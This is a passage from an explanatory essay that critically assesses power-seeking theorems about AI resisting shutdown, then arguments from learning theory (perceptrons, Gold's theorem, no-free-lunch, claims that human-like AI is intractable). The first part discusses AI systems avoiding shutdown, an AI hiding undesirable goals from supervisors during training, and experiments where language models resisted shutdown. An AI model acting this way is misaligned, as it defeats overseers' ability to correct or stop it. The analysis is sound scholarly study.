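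Cycles cause a similar problem. If an agent that stays on can only alternate between A and B, it gets the average of their rewards. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, shutdown is again optimal in four of the six ways to assign them to A, B and shutdown. The theorem about actions also requires that the agent can't go back and take the other option, so it does not apply to a robot that can go through one door, come back and try the other. The theory may still predict where such a robot will end up, but not which door it will try first.

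The definition of power assumes that the agent can find the best policy, which is often unrealistic. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but we would not normally say that every customer has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to the policies an agent knows how to find. They describe an environment in which one room has three exits and another has two. Two of the three exits open only if the agent picks one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An ideal agent has more power in the room with three exits, but an agent that learns by trial and error has more usable options in the other room.

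### From useful power to catastrophe

Even where the theorems apply, they are several steps away from a prediction of disaster. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

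The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe by seeking power depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The philosopher Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks this is not only because they expect to fail.

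Dmitri Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take and he might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligent machine would face much smaller drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. His answer is only partly convincing, because greater ability would make failure less likely and the work faster whatever the machine wanted, although it would not remove any objection the machine had to harming people.

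How strongly a system desires power matters too. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation states, which seek power without destroying all their competitors. One possible reason is that states give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of premise shifting, which means arguing for a different claim from the one the catastrophe argument needs. If we already know that an AI system is trying to disempower humanity, a theorem about avoiding shutdown helps explain why people might be unable to stop it. But the theorem gives us little reason to think that the system would try in the first place. The conjecture about resources could supply a reason, but Turner and colleagues offer no detailed argument for that conjecture.

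Their definition of power does not fill the gap either. An agent has more power in their sense when it is better placed to achieve its goals, and an agent whose goal is to save the whales could seek this kind of power without harming anyone. Gallow adds that we can make power useful by definition, for example by defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost. But that would not show that superintelligent machines will seek power, since free birthday candles are useful in the same sense and nobody infers that such machines will collect them.

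Thorstad raises a good objection to using the theorems to predict a catastrophe. The result about shutdown could still matter, because developers who discover a fault in a system need to be able to turn it off, even if the system doesn't seek power over people.

### Dreamland and the choice of states

Thorstad also argues that if the theorems did reveal a threat, it would be easy to remove. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has eight states in which the agent can stay, and the only alternatives are A and B. If all ten rewards are different, Dreamland contains the highest one in 80% of permutations. By the reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents should therefore choose to enter Dreamland.

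If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make AI systems retire. If it is wrong, that is probably because a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, and would value Dreamland about as much as shutdown. But then we can't infer much about whether an agent will go to a region from the number of states in it, as the original argument did. Thorstad finds the second answer more plausible.

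A defender of the theorems could plausibly argue that the real world offers an active agent far more outcomes worth caring about than Dreamland does, but they would be adding an assumption about what agents care about. In the theorems themselves, the options are whatever the modeller has listed as separate, and every state is equally able to have any of the rewards.

### Would a different permutation have been likely?

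An agent acts on its own reward function, not on permutations of it. The agents in the first two rows of the opening table value shutdown most, so they shut down, and the other four rows make no difference to them. Thorstad calls this the motivational inertness of permutations. He thinks the most natural way to make the count relevant is to say that such an agent was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other reward functions.

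He argues that this often isn't so. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her, three quarters of the permutations of his values favour a crime. The longer list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign values to actions at random.

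Training might likewise make some permutations much more likely than others. Suppose developers succeed in making shutdown the most valued of the three end states in 90% of the systems they train. Then 90% of the systems will shut down when given the choice, even though staying on is still optimal in four of the six permutations. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but may find this hard.

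How hard it is to train a system to behave as intended depends on facts about training that the theorems leave out. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered and learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry ones. He thinks such failures are typical of simple systems, and that language models understand instructions and morality much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence, because a system can answer well in conversation and still act differently when it has a task to finish and the means to do harm.

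As Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), theorems that assume almost nothing about designers can show at most that designers should use some judgement. More broadly, he argued that strong conclusions about what AI systems will do require substantive assumptions about how those systems learn and what they are trained on.

### Random desires

Thorstad draws this lesson partly from Gallow, who assumes as little as possible about an agent's goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. If Sia has to choose among n actions, he asks whether any of them has a better than 1/n chance of being the rational choice. He finds three biases:

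- Sia tends to leave less to chance.
- Sia tends to keep her present desires.
- Sia tends to choose actions that give her more choices later.

A simple case shows how a bias against chance can arise. Suppose Sia can have tea, coffee or an even lottery between them. The lottery's expected utility is halfway between the utilities of tea and coffee, so it can never be better than both, whatever her tastes. The bias towards options that leave more choices later resembles the results of Turner and colleagues. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping her desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

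Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. For example, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as quickly as possible would delay the milk by gathering resources first. He concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

Gallow's conclusion depends on which decisions Sia faces. Resources help mainly with later choices, so a model of a single choice can't show whether she would gather them. In a series of choices, gathering resources might give her more options later, and one of the biases Gallow identifies would then favour it. He accepts that this bias towards having more choices can overlap with seeking power in particular decisions. He has a natural way to spread probabilities over desires but knows of none for decisions,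 so he does not say how often the two overlap.

### Extensions of the theorems

Other researchers have tried relaxing some of the theorems' assumptions to bring them closer to real systems. The main extensions are *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023), and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, 2025).

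| Extension | Assumption it relaxes | Assumptions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and Tadepalli | The agent follows an optimal policy | Swapping parameters redirects the agent's behaviour, and every permutation counts equally |
| Krakovna and Kramar | The agent's goal is unrelated to its training | The agent learns a goal at random from those that fit its training, and shutdown comes up in a wholly new situation |
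| Tarsney | The agent collects rewards over time in a Markov decision process | The agent maximises expected utility, and its random goals favour no outcome in advance |

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with retargetability. A decision procedure has parameters, such as training rewards. The procedure is retargetable from shutdown to staying on if swapping some parameter values can turn any setting that leads to shutdown into one that leads to staying on. If n such swaps exist and always produce different settings, at least n times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutdown.

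The condition is very broad. A program that picks an end state at random satisfies it, and so does one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and shuts down only if the number is 1. These programs "tend to seek power" in the technical sense without wanting anything, so the result alone does not show that an agent has goals.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. Suppose a learning algorithm can find a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If the trained agent stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards will make it leave to get the sword. DQN, the algorithm Mnih's team used to learn Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the rewards are, so it is not retargetable in this way. Turner and Tadepalli therefore speculate that better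 training methods will be more retargetable and will produce agents that seek power in the real world.

The game also shows that the result depends on what we permute. The player starts with five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If we permute rewards among these actions, four out of five permutations favour something other than climbing down. If every action except climbing down were fatal, the same count would favour death, although most reward functions over later outcomes would favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli consider procedures that are retargetable over final outcomes more relevant because they are more useful in practice. That is reasonable, but it is an argument about which systems people will build.

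They also include a warning, which Turner developed elsewhere in 2022, that reward changes a network during training but does not guarantee that the trained agent will try to maximise reward in new situations. So even if most reward functions favour seeking power, an agent trained on one of them may not try to maximise it.

Krakovna and Kramar address this problem by considering every goal that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour was optimal both for reaching the coin and for reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

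They then suppose that the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down, and that none of the states it can reach from there occurred in training. Changing the rewards of these states does not affect what was optimal in training, so we can permute the rewards and the goal will still fit the training. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If n of those states are valuable enough to return to, then at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown (ignoring ties). With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

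Whether a state is valuable enough to return to depends on the discount factor. Suppose the agent can first reach a state on its third step and then return to it every five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, these visits add up to 0.9² + 0.9⁷ + 0.9¹² + … ≈ 1.98, more than the single visit that shutdown allows, so the state counts towards n. With a discount factor of 0.5, they add up to only about 0.26, so the state doesn't count.

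This result brings training into the theory, but under its assumptions training doesn't affect whether the agent accepts or avoids shutdown in a new situation. The agent has never visited the states beyond that situation, so any rewards for them fit its training equally well, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that the rewards are drawn uniformly from the possibilities. Theorists make a similar assumption when they average uniformly over all possible learning problems. Real networks generalise more systematically. In new levels, the CoinRun agent kept the preference for the end of the level that it had acquired in the old ones. A system might similarly carry over a habit of accepting shutdown, or of avoiding it, and we cannot work out which by counting permutations. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the simplifications they would like future work to relax.

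Tarsney works with decision trees made up of choices, chance events and final outcomes. His agent can have any utility function over the outcomes, so its goals need not be rewards that add up over time. He still assumes the agent maximises expected utility, although he is sceptical of the argument that capable agents must do so. He represents ignorance of the agent's goals by a probability distribution over utility functions that stays the same when we swap utilities between outcomes.

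On these assumptions he finds "an element of truth" in the claim that agents have reason to seek power, but he also proves that no suitable measure of power can rank every pair of options. In the example of the unreliable buttons, staying on was usually better than shutdown when the rewards were 10, 1 and 0, but usually worse when they were 10, 9 and 0. So we can't say which option gives more power without knowing something about how the agent values the outcomes, even if we treat all the outcomes alike.

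Tarsney thinks predictions of power-seeking are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Suppose an option gives an agent a 99% chance of being able to bring about its favourite outcome. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best outcome, that option is worth at least 0.99. Another option can be better only if it comes very close to giving the agent what it wants. This reasoning works for almost any goal, but it depends on the agent having such an opportunity. Tarsney presents his work as a partial defence of one premise in the argument for catastrophe, and says he is unsure how much weight to give the argument as a whole.

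*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes more specific assumptions about training. It suggests that an AI system with undesirable goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would reinforce those goals, and it might seek power more openly after training. Thorstad asks for substantive assumptions of this kind, but this one still needs evidence that the system has such goals and recognises when training has ended.

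### Evidence from language models

In some experiments, language models have acted to prevent their own shutdown, but this does not confirm that the theorems apply to them. A model might resist because its instructions emphasised finishing a task, because it imitated stories about machines that fight back, or because training had given it a goal it could not achieve if shut down. The theorems do not distinguish between these explanations, and none of the explanations requires the model's goals to be a random choice among permutations.

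A model that accepts shutdown does not refute the theorems either, because they allow for many reward functions that favour shutdown, including two of the six permutations in the opening example. No experiment could refute the proofs, but researchers could test whether counting permutations predicts what a particular training method produces. They could train many agents in one environment, permute the rewards between runs and record how often the agents avoid shutdown. If about two thirds did so in an environment like the opening example, the count would be a good predictor of that method's results when rewards are assigned at random.

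A test that assigns rewards at random would not show how often developers' systems resist shutdown, because developers don't choose rewards that way. Experiments on the models developers actually train give more direct evidence, provided the test situations resemble the ones in which people will use the models.

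## Have theorems about learning been stretched beyond their assumptions?

The power-seeking theorems leave out most facts about training. Theorems about learning deal with training directly, and the best-known ones are about what learners cannot do. People have used them to argue that neural networks are a dead end, that children are born with knowledge of grammar, that every problem needs its own learning method, and that no machine will learn to behave like a human. But each theorem covers a particular class of machines or problems, which may not include the ones the argument is about. And a proof that no learner can master every problem in a class doesn't show which of those problems are hard.

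### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early type of neural network, in the late 1950s. Its output comes from a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and returns 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt and his colleagues showed that his learning rule finds suitable weights after finitely many corrections, if there are any. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied when such weights exist.

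The simplest failure is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet four conditions:

| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

The two middle conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, which contradicts the last condition. So no weights work, and no learning rule can find any.

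Minsky and Papert's own theorems cover somewhat larger machines. Their perceptrons take a picture of black and white pixels as input. Each detector in a layer is connected to a limited number of pixels, and a single threshold unit weighs the detectors' outputs. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can determine whether the number of black pixels is odd only if at least one detector is connected to every pixel.

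A picture with three pixels shows why. Suppose each detector sees at most two of them. Shuffling the pixels doesn't change how many are black, so we can average the weights over all shuffles without changing any answer. The machine's total then depends only on m, the number of black pixels. It is at most a quadratic function of m, because the detectors for black pairs now contribute in proportion to the number of such pairs, m(m − 1)/2. But the total has to be low for m = 0, high for 1, low for 2 and high for 3, and a quadratic curve can't change direction twice.

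They also showed that detectors that see at most a fixed number of pixels cannot tell whether a figure in a large enough picture is in one piece. People find this hard too, as the figures on the book's cover show.

All these results assume that the machine has only one layer of adjustable weights, and those about pictures also assume that each detector receives only part of the picture. A network with one more layer can compute exclusive-or. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are on, and a third fires if the first does and the second does not. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute every logical function, and *Perceptrons* itself mentions that larger networks can do this.

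Minsky and Papert's low opinion of networks with more layers was a conjecture. They wrote that their intuitive judgement was that adding layers would be "sterile", and that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem. In a 1971 report to funding agencies, they said that virtually nothing was known about what such machines could compute, but that they believed the machines could compute little more than simple perceptrons.

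The conjecture was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues reported that networks with several layers could learn such tasks through backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weight accordingly. They called Minsky and Papert's pessimism about learning in multilayer machines misplaced. Minsky and Papert replied in the 1988 edition of their book that little of significance had changed since 1969. They predicted that networks trained this way would get stuck or learn too slowly as they grew, and that no single uniform design could handle large problems. Although the theorems still hold, this prediction also failed, as developers now train language models with billions of weights by backpropagation.

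Historians and researchers still disagree about how much harm Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* did. Many blame it for the decline of neural network research in the 1970s. Minsky and Papert answered that the research had stalled because nobody had a better method than Rosenblatt's for working out which weights had caused an error. Bernard Widrow, who worked on neural networks at the time, thought the proofs were "pretty much irrelevant" because they came a decade after Rosenblatt's machine and defined perceptrons too narrowly. The computer scientist Jordan Pollack thinks the book had more influence, because researchers took a small proof about local detectors as a reason to reject the whole idea. The book's effect is hard to separate from that of symbolic AI, which programmed computers with explicit rules and was competing for the same money and computing time.

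The perceptron theorems show limits on what a machine can represent, however it is trained. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve. He finds that many arguments that seem to be about representation are really about learning, because large networks can represent a very wide range of functions. These arguments need a different kind of theorem, one showing that a learner cannot find the right answer from the data even if it could represent that answer.

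### Gold's theorem and innate grammar

E. Mark Gold published the most famous of these in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). In his model, a language is a set of sentences. A learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from one language, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence in the language appears at least once. Nobody tells it which strings of words are not sentences. It guesses the language after each sentence, and succeeds if at some point it guesses correctly and never changes its guess after that. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the order of sentences.

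Imagine a set of tiny languages whose only sentences are "it is cold", "it is very cold", "it is very very cold" and so on. Language 1 allows at most one "very", language 2 allows at most two, and so on for every number. A further language, the unlimited one, allows any number. No learner can learn this whole class, because a speaker can use the following strategy:

1. Repeat all the sentences of language 1 until the learner guesses language 1.
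2. Add the sentences with two "very"s, and repeat all the sentences so far until the learner guesses language 2.
3. Carry on in the same way with languages 3, 4, 5 and so on.

If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, the speaker stays at that stage forever, and the learner fails to learn that stage's language. If the learner makes the expected guess at every stage, it hears every sentence of the unlimited language but changes its mind infinitely many times, so it fails to learn the unlimited language.

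Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives this proof for any class that contains an endless chain of languages, each including the one before, plus a language made up of all their sentences. The result depends on how the languages are related, not on the learner's memory or intelligence. If we remove the unlimited language from the example, a learner can learn all the others by always guessing the smallest language consistent with what it has heard.

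Many cognitive scientists have seen the theorem as evidence for innate grammar. Johnson reconstructs their argument as follows:

1. If nothing restricts which languages children consider, then natural languages are unlearnable, unless children also get negative evidence, meaning information about which strings are not sentences.
2. Children don't get negative evidence.
3. Natural languages are learnable, since children learn them.
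4. So something restricts which languages children consider.
5. Any such restriction must be innate, because children need it early and it seems too complicated for them to have learned.

A textbook account, LibreTexts' *Underdetermination and Innateness*, calls the problem Gold's paradox and describes innate cognitive architecture as one solution to it.

According to Johnson, critics of the argument have often misunderstood the theorem. Some thought it meant that a language as complex as English is unlearnable. But English, like any single language, is trivially learnable in Gold's sense, because a learner can guess English before hearing a word. Others objected that children, unlike Gold's learners, have biases and limited memories. This objection fails because the theorem covers learners with every possible bias and memory limit. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children could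 predict which sentences they will hear and treat a failed prediction as a sign that they have the wrong rule. But a child who does this still relies on the sentences heard so far, so Gold's speaker can fool that child as well.

Johnson's own objection is that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses.

| | Gold's sense | The sense that fits children |
|---|---|---|
| Who must succeed | At least one possible learner | Almost every normal child |
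| What the learner hears | Any sequence that covers the language, however strange | Almost any normal linguistic environment |
| Time allowed | Unlimited | Until about the age of five |
| What counts as success | Exactly the right language | The right language or one similar enough |

A language can be learnable in the everyday sense without being learnable in Gold's sense, and vice versa. Children learn their languages in the everyday sense, but Gold's theorem doesn't show that they need restrictions to do so. The theorem does apply to unrestricted learners if we mean learning in Gold's sense, which requires success in every logically possible environment. But we have no reason to believe that natural languages are learnable in that sense. Nobody has observed a child succeed in all those environments, and there are surely some in which any child would fail.

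Whether a class of languages is learnable depends heavily on the time allowed. Johnson cites an estimate that a child has acquired a language after about 4,280,000 sentences. If we added that deadline to Gold's definition, even a class of two overlapping languages would be unlearnable, because a speaker could say "it is cold", a sentence in both languages, 4,280,000 times before saying anything else, though no real parent does this. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's, which does not interfere with using a calculator.

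His objection defeats the argument for innate grammar but does not show that grammar is not innate. Linguists have other evidence on both sides, and Gold's mathematics does not involve innateness.

### Speakers who choose sentences at random

Gold's speaker watches the learner and picks sentences to mislead it. The result changes if the speaker picks sentences at random. Suppose speakers of the unlimited language use no "very" half of the time, one "very" a quarter of the time, two an eighth of the time and so on, so that one sentence in 16 has four or more. Speakers of language 3 never use more than three, but use the remaining sentences in the same relative proportions. After 100 sentences with at most three "very"s, the odds in favour of language 3 over the unlimited language have risen by a factor of (16/15)¹⁰⁰, or about 600. A learner that updates its probabilities in this way will,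 with probability 1, settle on the right language, even though the class is unlearnable in Gold's sense.

Prinz's suggestion therefore works for speakers like these. A sentence that never turns up is evidence against the languages in which it would be common. James Horning proved a general result of this kind in 1969 for grammars that assign a probability to each sentence. But the learner has to know something about these probabilities. If speakers of the unlimited language might use four "very"s once in a billion sentences, or once in a trillion, the learner can infer much less from never hearing them. Dana Angluin proved in 1988 that Gold's limits essentially still hold when sentences are sampled at random with no restrictions on the probabilities.

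Language models also provide practical evidence. They learn to write grammatical English mainly by predicting the next word of existing text, which seldom labels a string of words as ungrammatical. This makes it hard to argue that a learner needs a built-in grammar to learn a natural language from examples. But developers train large models on trillions of words, while 4,280,000 sentences of ten words each would contain only about 43 million words. The models' success therefore doesn't show that a child could learn a language without innate knowledge of grammar.

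Language models are not unrestricted learners either. Guerzhoy mentions an experiment in which Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested a claim by the linguist Noam Chomsky and others that such models learn possible and humanly impossible languages with equal ease. They trained the small model GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words, and others placed a grammatical marker a fixed number of words after the verb. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more easily. Its design, the transformer, also works well on images and other data, so the restriction that helped it was probably not specific to grammar.

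### No free lunch

David Wolpert (1996) proved that all learners are equally good on average if every possible problem counts equally. He and William Macready (1997) proved similar theorems about methods of searching for the best solution to a problem. People call these results no-free-lunch theorems.

A small example shows how these theorems work. You have tasted two berries from a bush and want to predict whether a third is sweet or sour. The three berries can be sweet or sour in eight combinations. One learner predicts that the third berry will taste like the second, and another predicts the opposite.

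| First berry | Second berry | Third berry | "Same as the second" | "Opposite of the second" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | Sweet | Sweet | Right | Wrong |
| Sweet | Sweet | Sour | Wrong | Right |
| Sweet | Sour | Sweet | Wrong | Right |
| Sweet | Sour | Sour | Right | Wrong |
| Sour | Sweet | Sweet | Right | Wrong |
| Sour | Sweet | Sour | Wrong | Right |
| Sour | Sour | Sweet | Wrong | Right |
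| Sour | Sour | Sour | Right | Wrong |

Both learners are right in four of the eight cases. So is any other learner, because whatever the first two berries taste like, the third is sweet in one of the two remaining cases and sour in the other. With more berries, the average accuracy on the untasted ones is still 50%.

Searching works the same way. Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, which again gives eight possibilities. Someone who opens two boxes finds at least one prize in six of the eight. This is true whichever two boxes they open, even if they look in the first before choosing the second.

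The essential assumption is the uniform average, which gives each row of the table the same weight. This amounts to assuming that the berries you have tasted tell you nothing about the rest, so it is not a neutral way to express ignorance. Anyone who thinks that berries on the same bush tend to taste alike should give more weight to the first and last rows. With those weights, the learner that expects more of the same does better.

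Researchers have often cited the theorems to argue that each kind of problem needs its own learning method. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems share a great deal of structure. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A short program can produce data with a pattern, but such data are a tiny fraction of all possible data. Fewer than one string of bits in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. A uniform average over all data sets is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless ones, from which no method could learn anything.

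Goldblum and colleagues show that real data are different by using trained networks to compress the labels. Suppose a million photographs each show either a cat or a dog. Writing down the labels takes a million bits. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 each time, a standard coding method needs only about 0.152 bits per label (−log₂ 0.9), or 152,000 bits in all. Describing the network might take another 100,000, bringing the total to about 252,000. The chance of compressing a million coin tosses this much is less than 1 in 2^700,000. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of several collections of images and of most of the data tables they tried. For the images, they could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were random.

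The networks were also biased towards simple patterns, including patterns they were not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertisement clicks into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to number sequences with simple formulas, and larger versions did so more strongly. Even untrained language models with random weights had some bias towards simple sequences.

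These findings undermine the claim that every problem needs its own method. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers now perform tasks that used to require separate, specially designed systems, the opposite of what Minsky and Papert predicted in 1988. But the findings also confirm that a learner needs a bias suited to its problems, as the theorems imply. AIXI's simplicity prior is a built-in bias, and whether it works well in the real world is an empirical question that mathematics cannot settle.

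Simplicity does not guarantee that learning is practical, either. A program for encrypting messages can be short, yet nobody without the key can predict its output from examples in a reasonable time. A learner with unlimited time could try every short program until one fitted the examples, but real learners have limited time.

### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

The most ambitious recent theorem concerns computing time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that no one can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of n bits, with something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including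 ones nobody has invented yet.

Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

P(A(s) ∈ Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a random situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in s. The fraction is the score of a program that picks behaviours at random. If a person might give 20 of 100 possible replies, guessing scores 20%, and a program that scores 21% could be good enough. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than something like 1/n² or 1/n³. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

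According to the theorem, this task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in time that grows only as some fixed power of n. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on widely believed but unproven conjectures related to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

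The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would yield a fast method for another, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is a set of random strings, each labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program below a certain length predicts every label, or no program below that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true.

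Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the learning method on them several times.
2. Test each resulting program on new examples and keep the best one.
3. If it does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

The method is supposed to find a program that beats chance when a perfect program exists, and it cannot find one when no perfect program exists. The answers would therefore almost always be correct. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have such a method.

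Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even a single coherent ability such as language or perception. They consider systems that seem human-like to be "decoys" that mislead scientists who use them as models of human thought. They also reject the claim that continued progress in machine learning will inevitably produce AGI.

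### Arbitrary data and human data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the article's proof addresses a different problem from its claim. The claim is about one distribution of examples, the one that human behaviour produces, but the reduction needs a method that works for any distribution that Perfect-vs-Chance might supply. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe Perfect-vs-Chance as somewhat unnatural, with no special connection to human cognition. Their proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that some efficient program could capture. Computer scientists have known similar results since the 1980s.

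To show that something has gone wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about humans, so it would also imply that learning to label photographs is intractable. But neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The same reasoning would even make it intractable to learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

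He compares the mistake to one about logic puzzles. A formula such as "(Ann or Bob comes) and (Ann doesn't come or Carl does)" sets conditions that all have to hold. No known method can quickly decide, for every formula of this kind, whether some choice of guests satisfies it, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But if every condition mentions at most two people, as in this example, a computer can solve even very long formulas quickly. A proof that the general problem is hard therefore doesn't show that a particular formula is hard to solve.

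Van Rooij and colleagues defend their result as a lower bound. They made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's by giving her perfect data and asking for very little. If she cannot succeed, a real engineer presumably can't either. Guerzhoy answers that they also made her task harder by requiring a method that works for any distribution. Nobody has shown that the easier conditions outweigh this requirement.

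The article's one restriction on the distributions is that a computer must be able to generate the examples efficiently, a condition Van Rooij has also emphasised online. It rules out some impossible tasks, but Guerzhoy points out that it still admits distributions unlike anything people do. For example, a program could quickly label each string by scrambling it with a cryptographic function, and learning to predict the labels would be hopeless. Human behaviour follows much stricter rules. Chess players almost always make legal moves, and the images people respond to have edges, surfaces and objects.

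Guerzhoy considers whether some human behaviour might be unlearnable for the same reason that encryption is. People can encrypt messages by hand, and nobody can predict the result without the key, because the data leave it out. But an AI system can be very human-like without guessing people's secret keys. Most people also need pen and paper for complicated calculations. If the data include the intermediate steps, the calculation becomes easier to learn, and if they include a computer program that does the calculation, there may be little left to learn.

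### Worst cases, average cases and a single case

The theorem is a worst-case result. It implies that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but it doesn't show that any of them fails on human behaviour. An average-case result would describe how well methods do on average over distributions drawn in some specified way. That would be more informative if the specification were realistic, but an unrealistic one can be misleading, as the uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorems shows.

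The standard definition of intractability is of little use for a single distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human behaviour comes from some computation, so a program that produces it exists. A "learning method" that ignores all data and prints this program would succeed at once. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but its existence means that a theorem about intractability has to cover a whole class of distributions. The class would have to contain only distributions similar to human behaviour to support van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion, and someone would have to define it mathematically. Guerzhoy regards the lack of such a definition as one of the main barriers to such a proof.

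Another barrier is that real learning methods have biases. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suited photographs. Some design might suit human behaviour equally well, and a proof of intractability would have to rule that out. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know that such a design exists, and he says he has not proved that learning human behaviour is tractable.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. If no physical process could do this tractably, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument has less force against van Rooij and colleagues than against more general scepticism. Evolution did not learn from a collection of human behaviour, so it could have succeeded even if Dr. Ingenia's task were hopeless. Intractability is also about how fast the work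 grows with n, and evolution only had to produce brains of a particular size.

### What working AI systems can show

No AI system could refute the proof, however well it imitated people. Its success would show that one distribution is learnable at the sizes tested, which the theorem allows. But it would count against the article's conclusion, which depends on human behaviour being among the hard cases. Each human ability that networks learn from data makes that assumption less plausible.

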